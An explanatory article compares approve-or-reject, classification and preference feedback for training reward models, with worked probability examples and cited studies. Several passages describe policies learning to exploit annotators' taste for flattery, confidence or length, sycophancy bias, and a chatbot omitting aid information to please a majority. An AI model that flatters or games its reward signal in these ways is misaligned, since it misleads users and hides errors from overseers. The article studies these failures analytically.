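# Does approve-or-reject feedback build systematic error into reward models?

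## Three kinds of feedback and how a reward model learns from them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train the other system or to choose among that system's outputs. They need such a model because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, though most people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The people who give the judgments, called annotators, are paid labellers in some projects and ordinary users of a product in others.

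Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind the first ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments on answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last step.

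In that last step, the reward model scores the answers instead of the annotators, and its scores reflect any mistakes it learned from their labels. Those labels depend on the question the developers asked the annotators.

### One answer, three questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Berlin Wall fell and when Germany reunified, and the chatbot replies that both happened in 1989. The Wall did fall in November 1989, but Germany didn't reunify until October 1990.

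A developer could show an annotator this answer (the candidate) above two buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down. A yes-or-no judgment on one candidate is called approval feedback. Neither button fits a half-right answer, so the annotator has to apply a private standard for how good an answer must be to be approved, called the acceptance threshold. A lenient annotator therefore approves an answer that a strict one rejects, even when both have noticed the same mistake.

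The developer could instead offer three categories: correct, partly correct and wrong. This is classification feedback, in which the annotator sees several stated categories and assigns an item to one or more of them. The lenient annotator and the strict one can now both record that the answer is partly correct, though they may still disagree about where that category ends.

The developer could instead collect preference feedback by showing a second answer and asking which is better. The second answer wins if it gives 1989 and 1990, but if it gives 1991 and 1992, the original wins despite its mistake. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

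Many studies use a fourth format, the rating, which scores one answer on a scale such as 1 to 5. Like approve-or-reject feedback, a rating is absolute, because the annotator sees no rival answer. But a rating can also express a middling opinion (the Berlin answer might get a 3), so a result about ratings may not hold for approve-or-reject feedback.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies approvals as "critique" and describes the drawbacks of each format. People find it hard to judge single items consistently because they have no built-in point of reference. In practice, the system's usual behaviour becomes the reference, so someone used to a worse chatbot may well give the Berlin answer a thumbs up. Comparisons provide an explicit reference, and Kaufmann and colleagues say they are less biased and more consistent than absolute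 ratings. But each comparison carries little information, so a reward model trained on comparisons can learn to reward an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany the winning answers. The claim about bias concerns ratings and doesn't establish how approvals would compare.

With only two categories, approving and classifying come very close. A yes to "Is this answer correct?" and a tick beside "correct" on a list of "correct" and "wrong" both enter the dataset as a 1. What may differ is how the annotator got there. The first question puts forward a single candidate, which a search engine, a model or some other candidate source has already picked out, and the second lays the options side by side. Researchers have compared the two most closely in image labelling, where the list of possible categories is long. (The similar-sounding phrase "approval-directed agents" names a proposal about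 what an AI should aim at, namely actions its overseer would rate highly, and not a way of labelling data.)

### From direct approval to mixed signals

Early systems learned directly from people's judgements of an agent's behaviour. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009, people scored an agent's actions and the system learned to predict the scores. COACH, a later method, treated the same sort of feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's current behaviour. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the shift to preferences began with two independent papers in 2011. The best-known successor came in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. Language-model developers began using this approach in 2019. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt,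 and OpenAI converted the rankings into pairwise comparisons.

Preferences are now one of several training signals. In the recipes Lambert describes in 2026, developers combine preference training with reinforcement learning on "verifiable rewards", where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Training for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

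Approval feedback has also come back through consumer products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji. Meta used it alongside a helpfulness model trained on expert annotators' preferences and a safety model. In the experiments, the helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 while the weight on hearts varied from 0 to 0.3. In a system like this, the other signals dilute an error in the approval labels, and developers choose how much by setting the weights.

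### The loss for each kind of label

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a score, written r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the labels. Two of the losses below use the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

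**Approvals.** Let a be 1 if the annotator approved and 0 if not. The model's predicted chance of approval is p = σ(r(x, y)), and the binary cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the annotator chose. If the Berlin answer has a score of 1, the predicted chance of approval is 73%. The loss is then 0.31 for a thumbs up and 1.31 for a thumbs down, so a rejection lowers the score more than an approval raises it. Each answer enters the loss on its own. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts this as an advantage and calls the method straightforward and stable for tasks where the outcome determines the quality.

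The formula works the same way wherever the 1s and 0s come from. Lambert gives the same loss for "outcome reward models", which predict whether a solution to a problem is correct and whose labels can come from an automatic checker. Meta used 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Most of the 0s must therefore come from people who expressed no opinion, which makes this a looser kind of approval feedback than a forced choice between yes and no.

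**Classes.** With several categories the model produces one score z(k) for each category k, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [sum of exp(z(j)) over all categories j]

loss = −log p(c), where c is the category the annotator chose

The loss is multi-class cross-entropy. If the model gives the Berlin answer a 20% chance of "correct", 70% of "partly correct" and 10% of "wrong", and the annotator picks "partly correct", the loss is 0.36. Lambert describes a working example, the process reward model, which labels each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect.

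To turn probabilities over categories into a reward, somebody has to assign each category a value. If "correct" counts as 1, "partly correct" as 0.5 and "wrong" as 0, the Berlin answer scores 0.55. It beats a riskier answer with a predicted 40% chance of being correct and 60% chance of being wrong, which scores 0.40. If "partly correct" counts as 0.2 instead, the Berlin answer scores 0.34 and loses. The annotators' labels are the same in both cases, so a classification system can go wrong at this step even when the labelling has no faults.

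**Preferences.** Here the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference between two scores. If the annotator chose answer y₁ over answer y₂,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 1 and 0 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 101 and 100. Training on pairwise comparisons is logistic regression on differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so the raw score doesn't measure absolute quality. A developer can't tell from the score whether the Berlin answer is good enough to show to a user.

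According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference between scores matters, and that it doesn't matter who the annotator is. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. One modest fix is to record how much raters disagree. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of machine translation, the training loss uses the share of raters who preferred each translation, so a 7-to-3 split counts as 0.7 and 0.3 rather than 1 and 0.

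Developers have no single standard way to train a reward model on ratings. They can train it to predict the rating itself, commonly by minimising the squared error, or they can convert the ratings into pairs. Lambert cites the UltraFeedback dataset, whose users pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. This conversion discards the size of the gap between ratings, so a 5 against a 4 is treated the same as a 5 against a 1. For Llama 2, Meta added the size of the gap back into the loss as a margin, but dropped it for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

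### The intended target and two kinds of error

All of these losses measure how well the scores fit the labels. None includes a term for the designer's intended target, which might be factual correctness or benefit to the user. Annotators' decisions determine what the fitted scores converge to, and the labels are in error to the extent that those decisions depart from the target. For example, a thumbs up for a charming but false answer is an error if the target is correctness, but not if the target is whether users enjoyed themselves.

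Collecting more labels averages out some errors but not others. Suppose annotators are meant to approve correct answers, and they see two answers to the same question, one correct and plainly written, the other wrong but fluent. In the first scenario, the annotators know the subject but are careless and press the wrong button 40% of the time for either answer. Each time the answers are shown, the correct one has a 60% chance of approval and the wrong one 40%. In the second scenario, nobody is careless, but many annotators miss the mistake and like the style. The correct answer still has a 60% chance of approval, but the wrong one has an 80% chance. The table gives the probability that the wrong answer gets more approvals.

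| Labels per answer | Careless annotators | Annotators misled by fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

The careless annotators make random errors. These shrink the gap between the two answers from 100 points to 20 but don't change their order, so the developer can still find the right ranking with enough labels. The misled annotators make a systematic error, meaning that they err in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. A better question, better-informed annotators, or a different signal might help.

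Han and colleagues found that their reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns down a request, even when the refusal is right. The problem persisted even with a million examples. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, and the team relied on the separate safety model to limit the problem.

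The same problem can arise with other kinds of feedback. If 60% of annotators prefer the fluent wrong answer when they see both, a Bradley–Terry model will learn to prefer it too. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including biases toward long answers and toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Systematic error in approval labels therefore counts against the approve-or-reject question only if asking annotators to classify or compare answers would have avoided it.

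Leniency alone does not necessarily create such a bias. If it raises every answer's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the policy cannot exploit it. Leniency becomes a problem when annotators are more lenient toward some answers than others and the policy can produce the features they favor.

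## Mathematical models of a single annotator

Whether leniency does harm depends on how an annotator decides to approve an answer. The standard psychological model of such decisions is signal detection theory, which is used in experiments where a person reports whether a faint light or sound was present. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on why people overlook things in plain view, describes the usual version. The person receives evidence mixed with random noise and answers yes when the evidence exceeds a criterion. The criterion can shift with the payoffs, so someone who gains a lot from spotting a real light and loses little from a false alarm will say yes on weaker evidence. In approve-or-reject feedback, the quality of the answer corresponds to the light, and the annotator's acceptance threshold is the criterion.

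### An annotator with a threshold

Let q be an answer's true quality and t the annotator's threshold. On each reading the annotator perceives q plus some noise, which here follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The annotator approves if the perceived quality is above t, so

P(approve) = Φ(q − t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

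Suppose a good answer has quality 1 and a bad one has quality 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the annotator approves the good answer 69% of the time and the bad one 31%. With a threshold of −0.5, the figures are 93% and 69%. The lenient annotator lets most bad answers through but is no worse at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory measures that ability with a quantity called sensitivity:

d′ = z(approval rate for good answers) − z(approval rate for bad answers)

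where z is the inverse of Φ. For the strict annotator d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and for the lenient one it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

Now show the annotator both answers and ask which is better. The annotator picks whichever looks better at that moment, and since each perception has its own noise, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2:

P(pick the good answer) = Φ((q₁ − q₂)/√2)

With a quality gap of 1, the annotator picks the good answer 76% of the time. The threshold does not appear in the formula, so the strict and the lenient annotator pick the good answer equally often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives this formula as the Thurstonian model, which differs from Bradley–Terry only in the assumed shape of the noise.

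A fixed threshold leaves the ranking intact, but an annotator's threshold may drift. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists time-varying bias, along with inflated or conservative scoring, among the calibration problems that comparisons avoid. Suppose the annotator is strict in the morning and lenient in the afternoon. A good answer judged in the morning and a bad answer judged in the afternoon then each have a 69% chance of approval. If the developer shuffles the answers, the drift only adds noise. If the annotator judges the old model's answers in the morning and the new model's in the afternoon, the drift raises the new model's approval rate relative to the old one's, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. In a comparison, the annotator judges both answers at the same time, so the drift cancels.

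The threshold may also depend on the prompt. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) assume that annotators set a higher threshold for answers to factual questions than for creative writing. This variation has little effect on the ranking, because a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, which all face the same threshold.

Even a constant threshold makes labels less informative if it is extreme. With a threshold of −2, the annotator approves the good answer 99.9% of the time and the bad one 97.7%. The good answer still ranks higher, but a developer needs about 18 times as many labels to detect the difference as with a threshold of 0.5.

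### A taste for flattery

Suppose next that the bad answer flatters the annotator, which adds 0.8 to its perceived quality.

| Annotator | Approves good answer | Approves bad answer | Picks good answer over bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.5), no flattery | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| Lenient (−0.5), no flattery | 93% | 69% | 76% |
| Strict, bad answer flatters | 69% | 62% | 56% |
| Lenient, bad answer flatters | 93% | 90% | 56% |

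Flattery in the bad answer shrinks the perceived gap from 1 to 0.2, so in a forced choice the annotator picks the good answer only slightly more than half the time. If the flattery were worth 1.2, the annotator would approve the bad answer more often than the good one at any threshold, and would pick the good answer in only 44% of comparisons. Both approvals and comparisons favor the bad answer once the bonus for flattery exceeds the difference in quality. A comparison cancels whatever the annotator applies equally to both answers, such as a threshold, but not a bonus that only one of them receives.

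Flattery is one example of a taste error, in which a feature other than the intended target changes how good an answer looks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example, in which a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

This result depends on flattery being worth the same 0.8 in both formats. An annotator who sees the good answer beside the flattering one might notice the mistake, in which case comparing would help. Or the contrast might make the flattery more appealing. We can't tell from the model which would happen, so only experiments can show whether changing the question reduces taste errors.

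A developer also can't tell the type of error from the labels alone. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* makes a similar point about choice experiments with animals, where a shift in choices may come from distorted perception or from a habit of deciding one way, and the same response curve fits both. With approvals, an annotator with a threshold of 0.5 approves the flattering bad answer 62% of the time, and an annotator with a threshold of −0.3 would approve a plain bad answer just as often. To tell whether flattery or a lower threshold is the cause, the developer needs other information, such as answers of known quality, some flattering and some not.

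Forced choices can also introduce bias. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection* (2013) describes how a low criterion leads people to report things that aren't there, and presents the forced choice as an alternative. But a person who detects nothing still has to pick a location, and may always guess the same one. Similarly, an annotator who can't decide between chatbot answers may always pick the first. Developers can turn this habit into random noise by shuffling the order of the answers, which is easier than removing a preference for flattering answers.

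### Labels that inherit the candidate source's mistakes

An approval also depends on which labels the annotator is shown. Suppose a candidate source proposes one label for each of 1,000 items, and 700 of the labels are right and 300 are near-misses. Annotators approve right labels 95% of the time and near-misses 80% of the time, so they accept 665 right labels and 240 wrong ones. Their checking raises the share of right labels from 70% to only about 73%. They also reject 95 labels, of which 35 were right.

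By Bayes' rule, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If half the source's proposals are right, 54% of the accepted labels will be right, and if 90% are, 91% will be. The accuracy of the accepted labels therefore depends mostly on the source, and so do the mistakes they contain. If a chatbot habitually dates German reunification to 1989, the accepted errors will all give that date, and collecting more labels from the same chatbot will add more of them. This is a candidate-source error, and it can arise even if the annotator's threshold stays fixed and no answer flatters the annotator.

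In the signal-detection model, showing the right label and the near-miss side by side helps if the source is poor but hurts if it is good. Approval rates of 95% and 80% imply that the right label looks better by 0.80 on average. An annotator choosing between the two would therefore pick the right one about 71% of the time, regardless of which one the source had proposed. This is much higher than the 54% from the poor source, but much lower than the 91% from the good one, because the choice ignores the information in the source's proposal. A longer list with several near-misses would lower the 71%. Seeing the alternatives might raise it by drawing attention to a detail that separates them, but the model leaves out this effect.

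Rho and Lee recommend reading a high share of rejections as a sign that the system produces poor answers. In the signal-detection model, a strict annotator would also reject a high share of answers, so a developer would have to hold the threshold fixed before drawing that conclusion.

### Answers the annotator never sees

A reward model's loss is a sum with one term for each judgment. An answer that no annotator saw has no term, so the data fit equally well whether its true approval rate is 5% or 95%. If a chatbot always answers 1989 and annotators reject it every time, the developer learns that 1989 is a bad answer but not that 1990 is a good one.

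The reward model will still score the 1990 answer, based on its resemblance to labeled answers. Sun and colleagues point out that this already happens throughout preference training. In the usual dataset each answer appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate its score separately, so the model has to predict scores from features of the text. This prediction works for a new answer if the features that predicted approval before still track quality. Training data containing only the system's own answers cannot show whether they do.

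Preferences have the same gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reward as underdetermined outside the data's coverage, and adds that if all the losing answers are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse habits of refusal or format but not subtle truthfulness. The mathematical guarantees in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assume, for both ratings and preferences, that the feedback covers the actions the best policy would take.

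Preferences need more coverage than approvals in one respect. If an annotator compares answer A with B and answer C with D, these comparisons give no information about how A ranks against C, unless the answers share features that link them. Approvals do, provided the annotator judged all four answers against the same threshold. Comparisons have the advantage of always including a second answer, which a developer can take from another model or a human writer. But the developer could also collect approvals of such answers, so this advantage comes more from the choice of candidates than from the format.

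When the possible answers can be listed, classification can let an annotator choose one the chatbot never proposed, such as 1990 from a list of 1989, 1990 and 1991. Nobody can list every possible essay or piece of advice, and for these the categories usually describe the quality of the one answer shown. The annotator then depends on the source of candidate answers as much when classifying as when approving.

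### What each loss converges to

Suppose the true chance that annotators approve an answer is π, and the reward model predicts p. Over many labels, the average cross-entropy loss approaches

expected loss = −[π log p + (1 − π) log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

π/p = (1 − π)/(1 − p), and therefore p = π

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction converges to the probability of approval, π, and the score converges to the log-odds of approval, r = log[π/(1 − π)]. The probability that the answer is right doesn't enter the calculation. With the strict annotator, the flattering bad answer gets a predicted approval probability of 62% and a score of 0.48, even if it is certainly false.

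A constant threshold matters little for ranking because leniency raises every answer's log-odds by nearly the same amount. The increase would be exactly the same if the noise followed a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, since the log-odds would then equal q − t. With normal noise and no flattery, the gap between the good and bad answers' log-odds is 1.61 for the strict annotator and 1.83 for the lenient one. The effect is larger if a developer uses the approval probability itself as the reward, because the gap is then 38 percentage points for the strict annotator and 24 for the lenient one.

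Rho and Lee show that resampling the training data to change the proportion of yeses and noes also shifts the scores, by the logarithm of the change in odds. By this formula, the hundredfold increase in the share of hearts in Han and colleagues' training data adds about 4.7 to every score, so a message with a real 0.1% chance of a heart would get a prediction of 10%. The ranking stays the same, but the output overstates the chance of a heart unless it is corrected for the shift.

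**Preferences.** The same derivation applies to a pair of answers. The predicted probability σ(r₁ − r₂) converges to the share of comparisons in which annotators pick the first answer. In the worked example, a share of 76% gives a score gap of 1.15, and flattery reduces the gap to 0.23. With three or more answers, the Bradley–Terry model may be unable to match every share, and minimizing the loss then gives the closest fit.

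Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the scores converge to the true reward apart from an unknown constant. In their model, an annotator compares two answers after adding a personal bias to the true reward of each. One condition is that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. A taste that annotators share moves the centre away from zero, so the proof covers annotators who err in different directions but not annotators who all like flattery.

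In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) make a broader assumption. They allow labels such as "slightly better" and "same as", and require only that the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Any scale that meets this condition has the same expected loss, and finer scales reduce random error. To help annotators meet it, Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. But these labels measure the population's preference. If most people like flattery, unbiased labels will favor it, and a designer who wants correct answers will get a systematic error even though the assumption holds.

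With the multi-class loss, the model's predictions converge to the probability that annotators choose each category. To show how this affects flattery, we give the annotator two thresholds. The annotator labels an answer "wrong" if its perceived quality is below 0, "partly correct" if it is between 0 and 1, and "correct" if it is above 1. The last column counts "wrong" as 0, "partly correct" as 0.5 and "correct" as 1.

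| Answer | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 34% | 16% | 0.67 |
| Bad | 16% | 34% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Bad but flattering | 42% | 37% | 21% | 0.60 |

Flattery nearly closes the gap here too. An extra category records more about what the annotator perceived, but it doesn't correct the perception. Classification would reduce a taste error only if the wording of the categories changed what the annotator looks for.

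### What preferences leave out

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so they can't show whether an answer is acceptable. Rho and Lee study how this affects best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one, even if all N are bad.

Their remedy is to let annotators reject every answer on the screen. If R(yᵢ) is the score of answer yᵢ, measured against the option of rejecting them all, then

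P(choose yᵢ) = exp(R(yᵢ)) / [1 + sum of exp(R(yⱼ)) over all answers j]

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. A positive score means that annotators are more likely to choose the answer than to reject everything, and a negative score means the opposite. With only one answer, the formula becomes σ(R(y)), which is the approval model. Approval feedback therefore contains the information about rejection that preferences lack. Some preference datasets have collected this information and discarded it. For example, HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators mark both answers as invalid, then excluded those pairs.

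In Rho and Lee's experiments, ordinary best-of-N let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. Stopping only when an answer passed a calibrated threshold cut these failures by 70% on a task built from IMDB film reviews. The result concerns how a system selects answers, not how developers train it. The annotator also decides what is acceptable, so a flattering falsehood that the annotator accepts would count as a success.

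Preferences also don't record how much better the winner is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models that answer three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, though any sensible developer would choose A. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from such comparisons. The theorem concerns a single evaluator, so the problem remains even when annotators agree.

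The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often annotators choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so the frequency can't be measured.

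The objection also applies to approvals. A yes-or-no label supplies an absolute level, but it doesn't measure how much the user gains or loses. In the signal-detection model, the approval rate shows how far an answer lies above the threshold only relative to the noise. If annotators never miss a spelling mistake or dangerous advice, they will reject an answer containing either one every time, even though dangerous advice can do the user much more harm.

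Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Annotators reported taking 6% to 10% longer per example. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on simple preferences. This shows that the amounts are informative, but the test favoured the first model because it had trained on the same kind of label it had to predict. If annotators were willing to pay for flattery, the model would also learn to reward it.

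### Do ratings lose to preferences in theory?

The case for comparisons is usually that they contain less noise, or random error, than scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran a variety of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that comparisons had less noise per judgment than numerical scores and were typically faster to collect, though each one carried less information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which also concerns random error, gives conditions under which the lower noise makes up for the lost information. These conditions depend on the noise levels and the range of true values, but not on the number of items or labels.

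Ji and colleagues added bias to the model of the annotator. They studied a contextual bandit, a problem in which a system sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, much as a chatbot answers a single prompt. The system learns from a fixed set of human feedback and is judged by how far its average reward falls below that of the best policy.

In an older model, a rating is the true reward plus a bias specific to that action plus noise. If the bias is large enough, a worse action gets a higher average rating than the best one, and the best action can't be identified from any amount of data. Ji and colleagues consider this unrealistic because they think a biased annotator should still identify the best action on average. They replace the sum with a general function of the true reward and normally distributed noise, and impose three conditions. The average rating must rise whenever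 the true reward rises. The rating must be a polynomial in the noise, with errors symmetric around the average. The bias must not distort differences in reward too much.

They then test a cautious learning rule, which averages the ratings for each action, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with few ratings, and picks the action with the highest result. If the data cover the best action but include many others with only one rating each, the rule can fail no matter how large the dataset is. The noise in their model sometimes produces extremely high ratings, and with so many actions, at least one is likely to get a rating too high for the penalty to offset.

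Their second result concerns data that cover all actions evenly. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, and they conclude that the system's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of ratings. Halving the shortfall would then take 16 times as many ratings, instead of the usual four. But the example breaks their third condition, which requires the gap between two average ratings to be at most a fixed multiple of the squared gap in reward. For rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, the ratings differ by 0.0101 and the squared gap is 0.0001, a ratio of 101, and the ratio grows without limit as the rewards get closer. The slower rate therefore doesn't follow from the theorem for this example.

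Ji and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that, with preferences, the shortfall shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with no bias. When they give preferences the same bias as ratings, in a simple problem with two actions, preferences need at least as many labels as ratings unless the ratings are very noisy. Ji and colleagues infer that preferences succeed in practice because real preference data contain less bias and uncertainty. Measurements by Shah and colleagues support the claim about uncertainty, but the claim about bias is a guess, because preferences could succeed for other reasons.

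The rating model only partly fits approvals. With a fixed threshold and no taste errors, the approval rate Φ(q − t) always rises with quality, as the first condition requires. Flattery breaks the model because two answers of equal quality can then have different approval rates, and a flattery bonus of 1.2 reverses the order of the good and bad answers. Ji and colleagues assume that such reversals don't occur in either ratings or preferences, so their theorems can't show which format is less vulnerable to them.

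The condition on noise fails even without flattery. A yes-or-no label jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and no polynomial in the noise can jump like that. The label's errors are also symmetric only when the approval rate is 50%. When the approval rate is 69%, a yes (1) is 0.31 above the average label and a no (0) is 0.69 below it.

This mismatch partly favours approvals, because the failure with sparse data requires ratings that can be extremely high, and an approval can never be higher than 1. Ji and colleagues cite proofs that the cautious rule finds the best policy when extreme errors are rare enough, which is always true of labels limited to 0 and 1. But with approvals, the rule would find the policy with the highest approval rate, which is the best policy only if the annotators' tastes don't change the order of the answers.

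## Mathematical models of many annotators

When several people label the same answers, their labels can differ even if nobody makes a mistake, because an answer that helps one person may be useless to another. A reward model trained on everyone's approvals converges to the share of people who find an answer acceptable, while one trained on everyone's preferences gives high scores to answers that often win comparisons. Neither model's score is the average benefit to users, which many designers would choose as the target.

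To compare the three, suppose that each person's benefit from an answer is a number from 0 to 1, called its value, and that a given number represents the same benefit for everyone. The second assumption is debatable, but averaging values across people makes little sense without it.

### Two cases

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

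In a version with invented numbers, answer A leaves out the grants and answer B includes them. For 60% of users, A is worth 0.6 and B, which is a little longer, is worth 0.55. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.9.

In another case, users ask how vaccines work. Answer A is a short summary worth 0.55 to everyone. Answer B is a full explanation worth 0.95 to 90% of users and 0.45 to the other 10%, who find it too technical.

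Suppose everyone has an acceptance threshold of 0.5 and always prefers the answer with the higher value.

| Question and answer | Average value | Share who approve | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| College, A (no grants) | 0.36 | 60% | 60% |
| College, B (grants) | 0.69 | 100% | 40% |
| Vaccines, A (summary) | 0.55 | 100% | 10% |
| Vaccines, B (full explanation) | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |

On the college question, more users prefer A, but B gets more approvals and has the higher average value. A comparison counts a user who loses 0.05 the same as a user who gains 0.9, so the option favored by the larger group wins.

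On the vaccine question, approvals favor the summary (A), while preferences and average value favor the full explanation (B). Most users value B 0.4 more than A, but they approve both, so the labels don't record the difference. The other users value B only 0.1 less than A, but that puts it below the approval threshold. A policy trained on these approvals would learn to give answers that everyone finds just good enough.

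Both mistakes are systematic errors, but the approval results depend on the threshold. At 0.58, approvals would pick the wrong answer to the college question because the majority would reject B. At 0.6, they would pick the right answer to the vaccine question because everyone would reject the summary.

### The Borda count

With more than two answers, a reward model trained on preferences has to combine the results of many different comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after an eighteenth-century voting method. For answer a, among m answers,

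BC(a) = [sum of p(a, b) over all m answers b] / m

where p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b, and a counts as winning half the time against itself. The Borda count is therefore an answer's average win rate.

The proof allows for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income. It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that in practice developers have few comparisons and need a model that generalizes across prompts, so their reward models only approximate the Borda ranking.

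An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose the developer adds an answer C to the college question, and C mentions the grants but is badly written.

| Answer | Value to 60% | Value to 40% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no grants) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| B (grants) | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| C (grants, badly written) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

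Adding C makes B the winner, because B beats C in every comparison while A beats C in only 60%. The source of candidate answers can therefore change which answer gets the highest reward without changing anyone's opinion. C ranks last, although its average value is much higher than A's. Adding C would not change the approval rates of A and B, provided it didn't shift anyone's threshold for approval.

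Annotators can also take advantage of this. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.43 and A would win. With approvals, they could also make A win by rejecting B, which would then have 40% approval to A's 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals an average of each person's percentile ranking of the answer. This makes the three quantities easy to compare:

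- To get the average value, take each person's value as it is.
- To get the approval rate, replace the value with 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't.
- To get the Borda count, replace the value with the share of answers that the person values less, counting ties as half.

Percentiles tend to shrink very strong likes and dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this harmful in the Pell Grant example, but also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

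They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from error-free comparisons, however many it has. If the majority group valued A at 0.95 instead of 0.6 and B at 0.05 instead of 0.55, the comparisons between A and B would be the same, but A would have the higher average.

Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. In a dataset that Anthropic published, annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both. Any compromise between the two goals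 might produce a figure in the middle, so the experiment doesn't prove that the Borda count was responsible.

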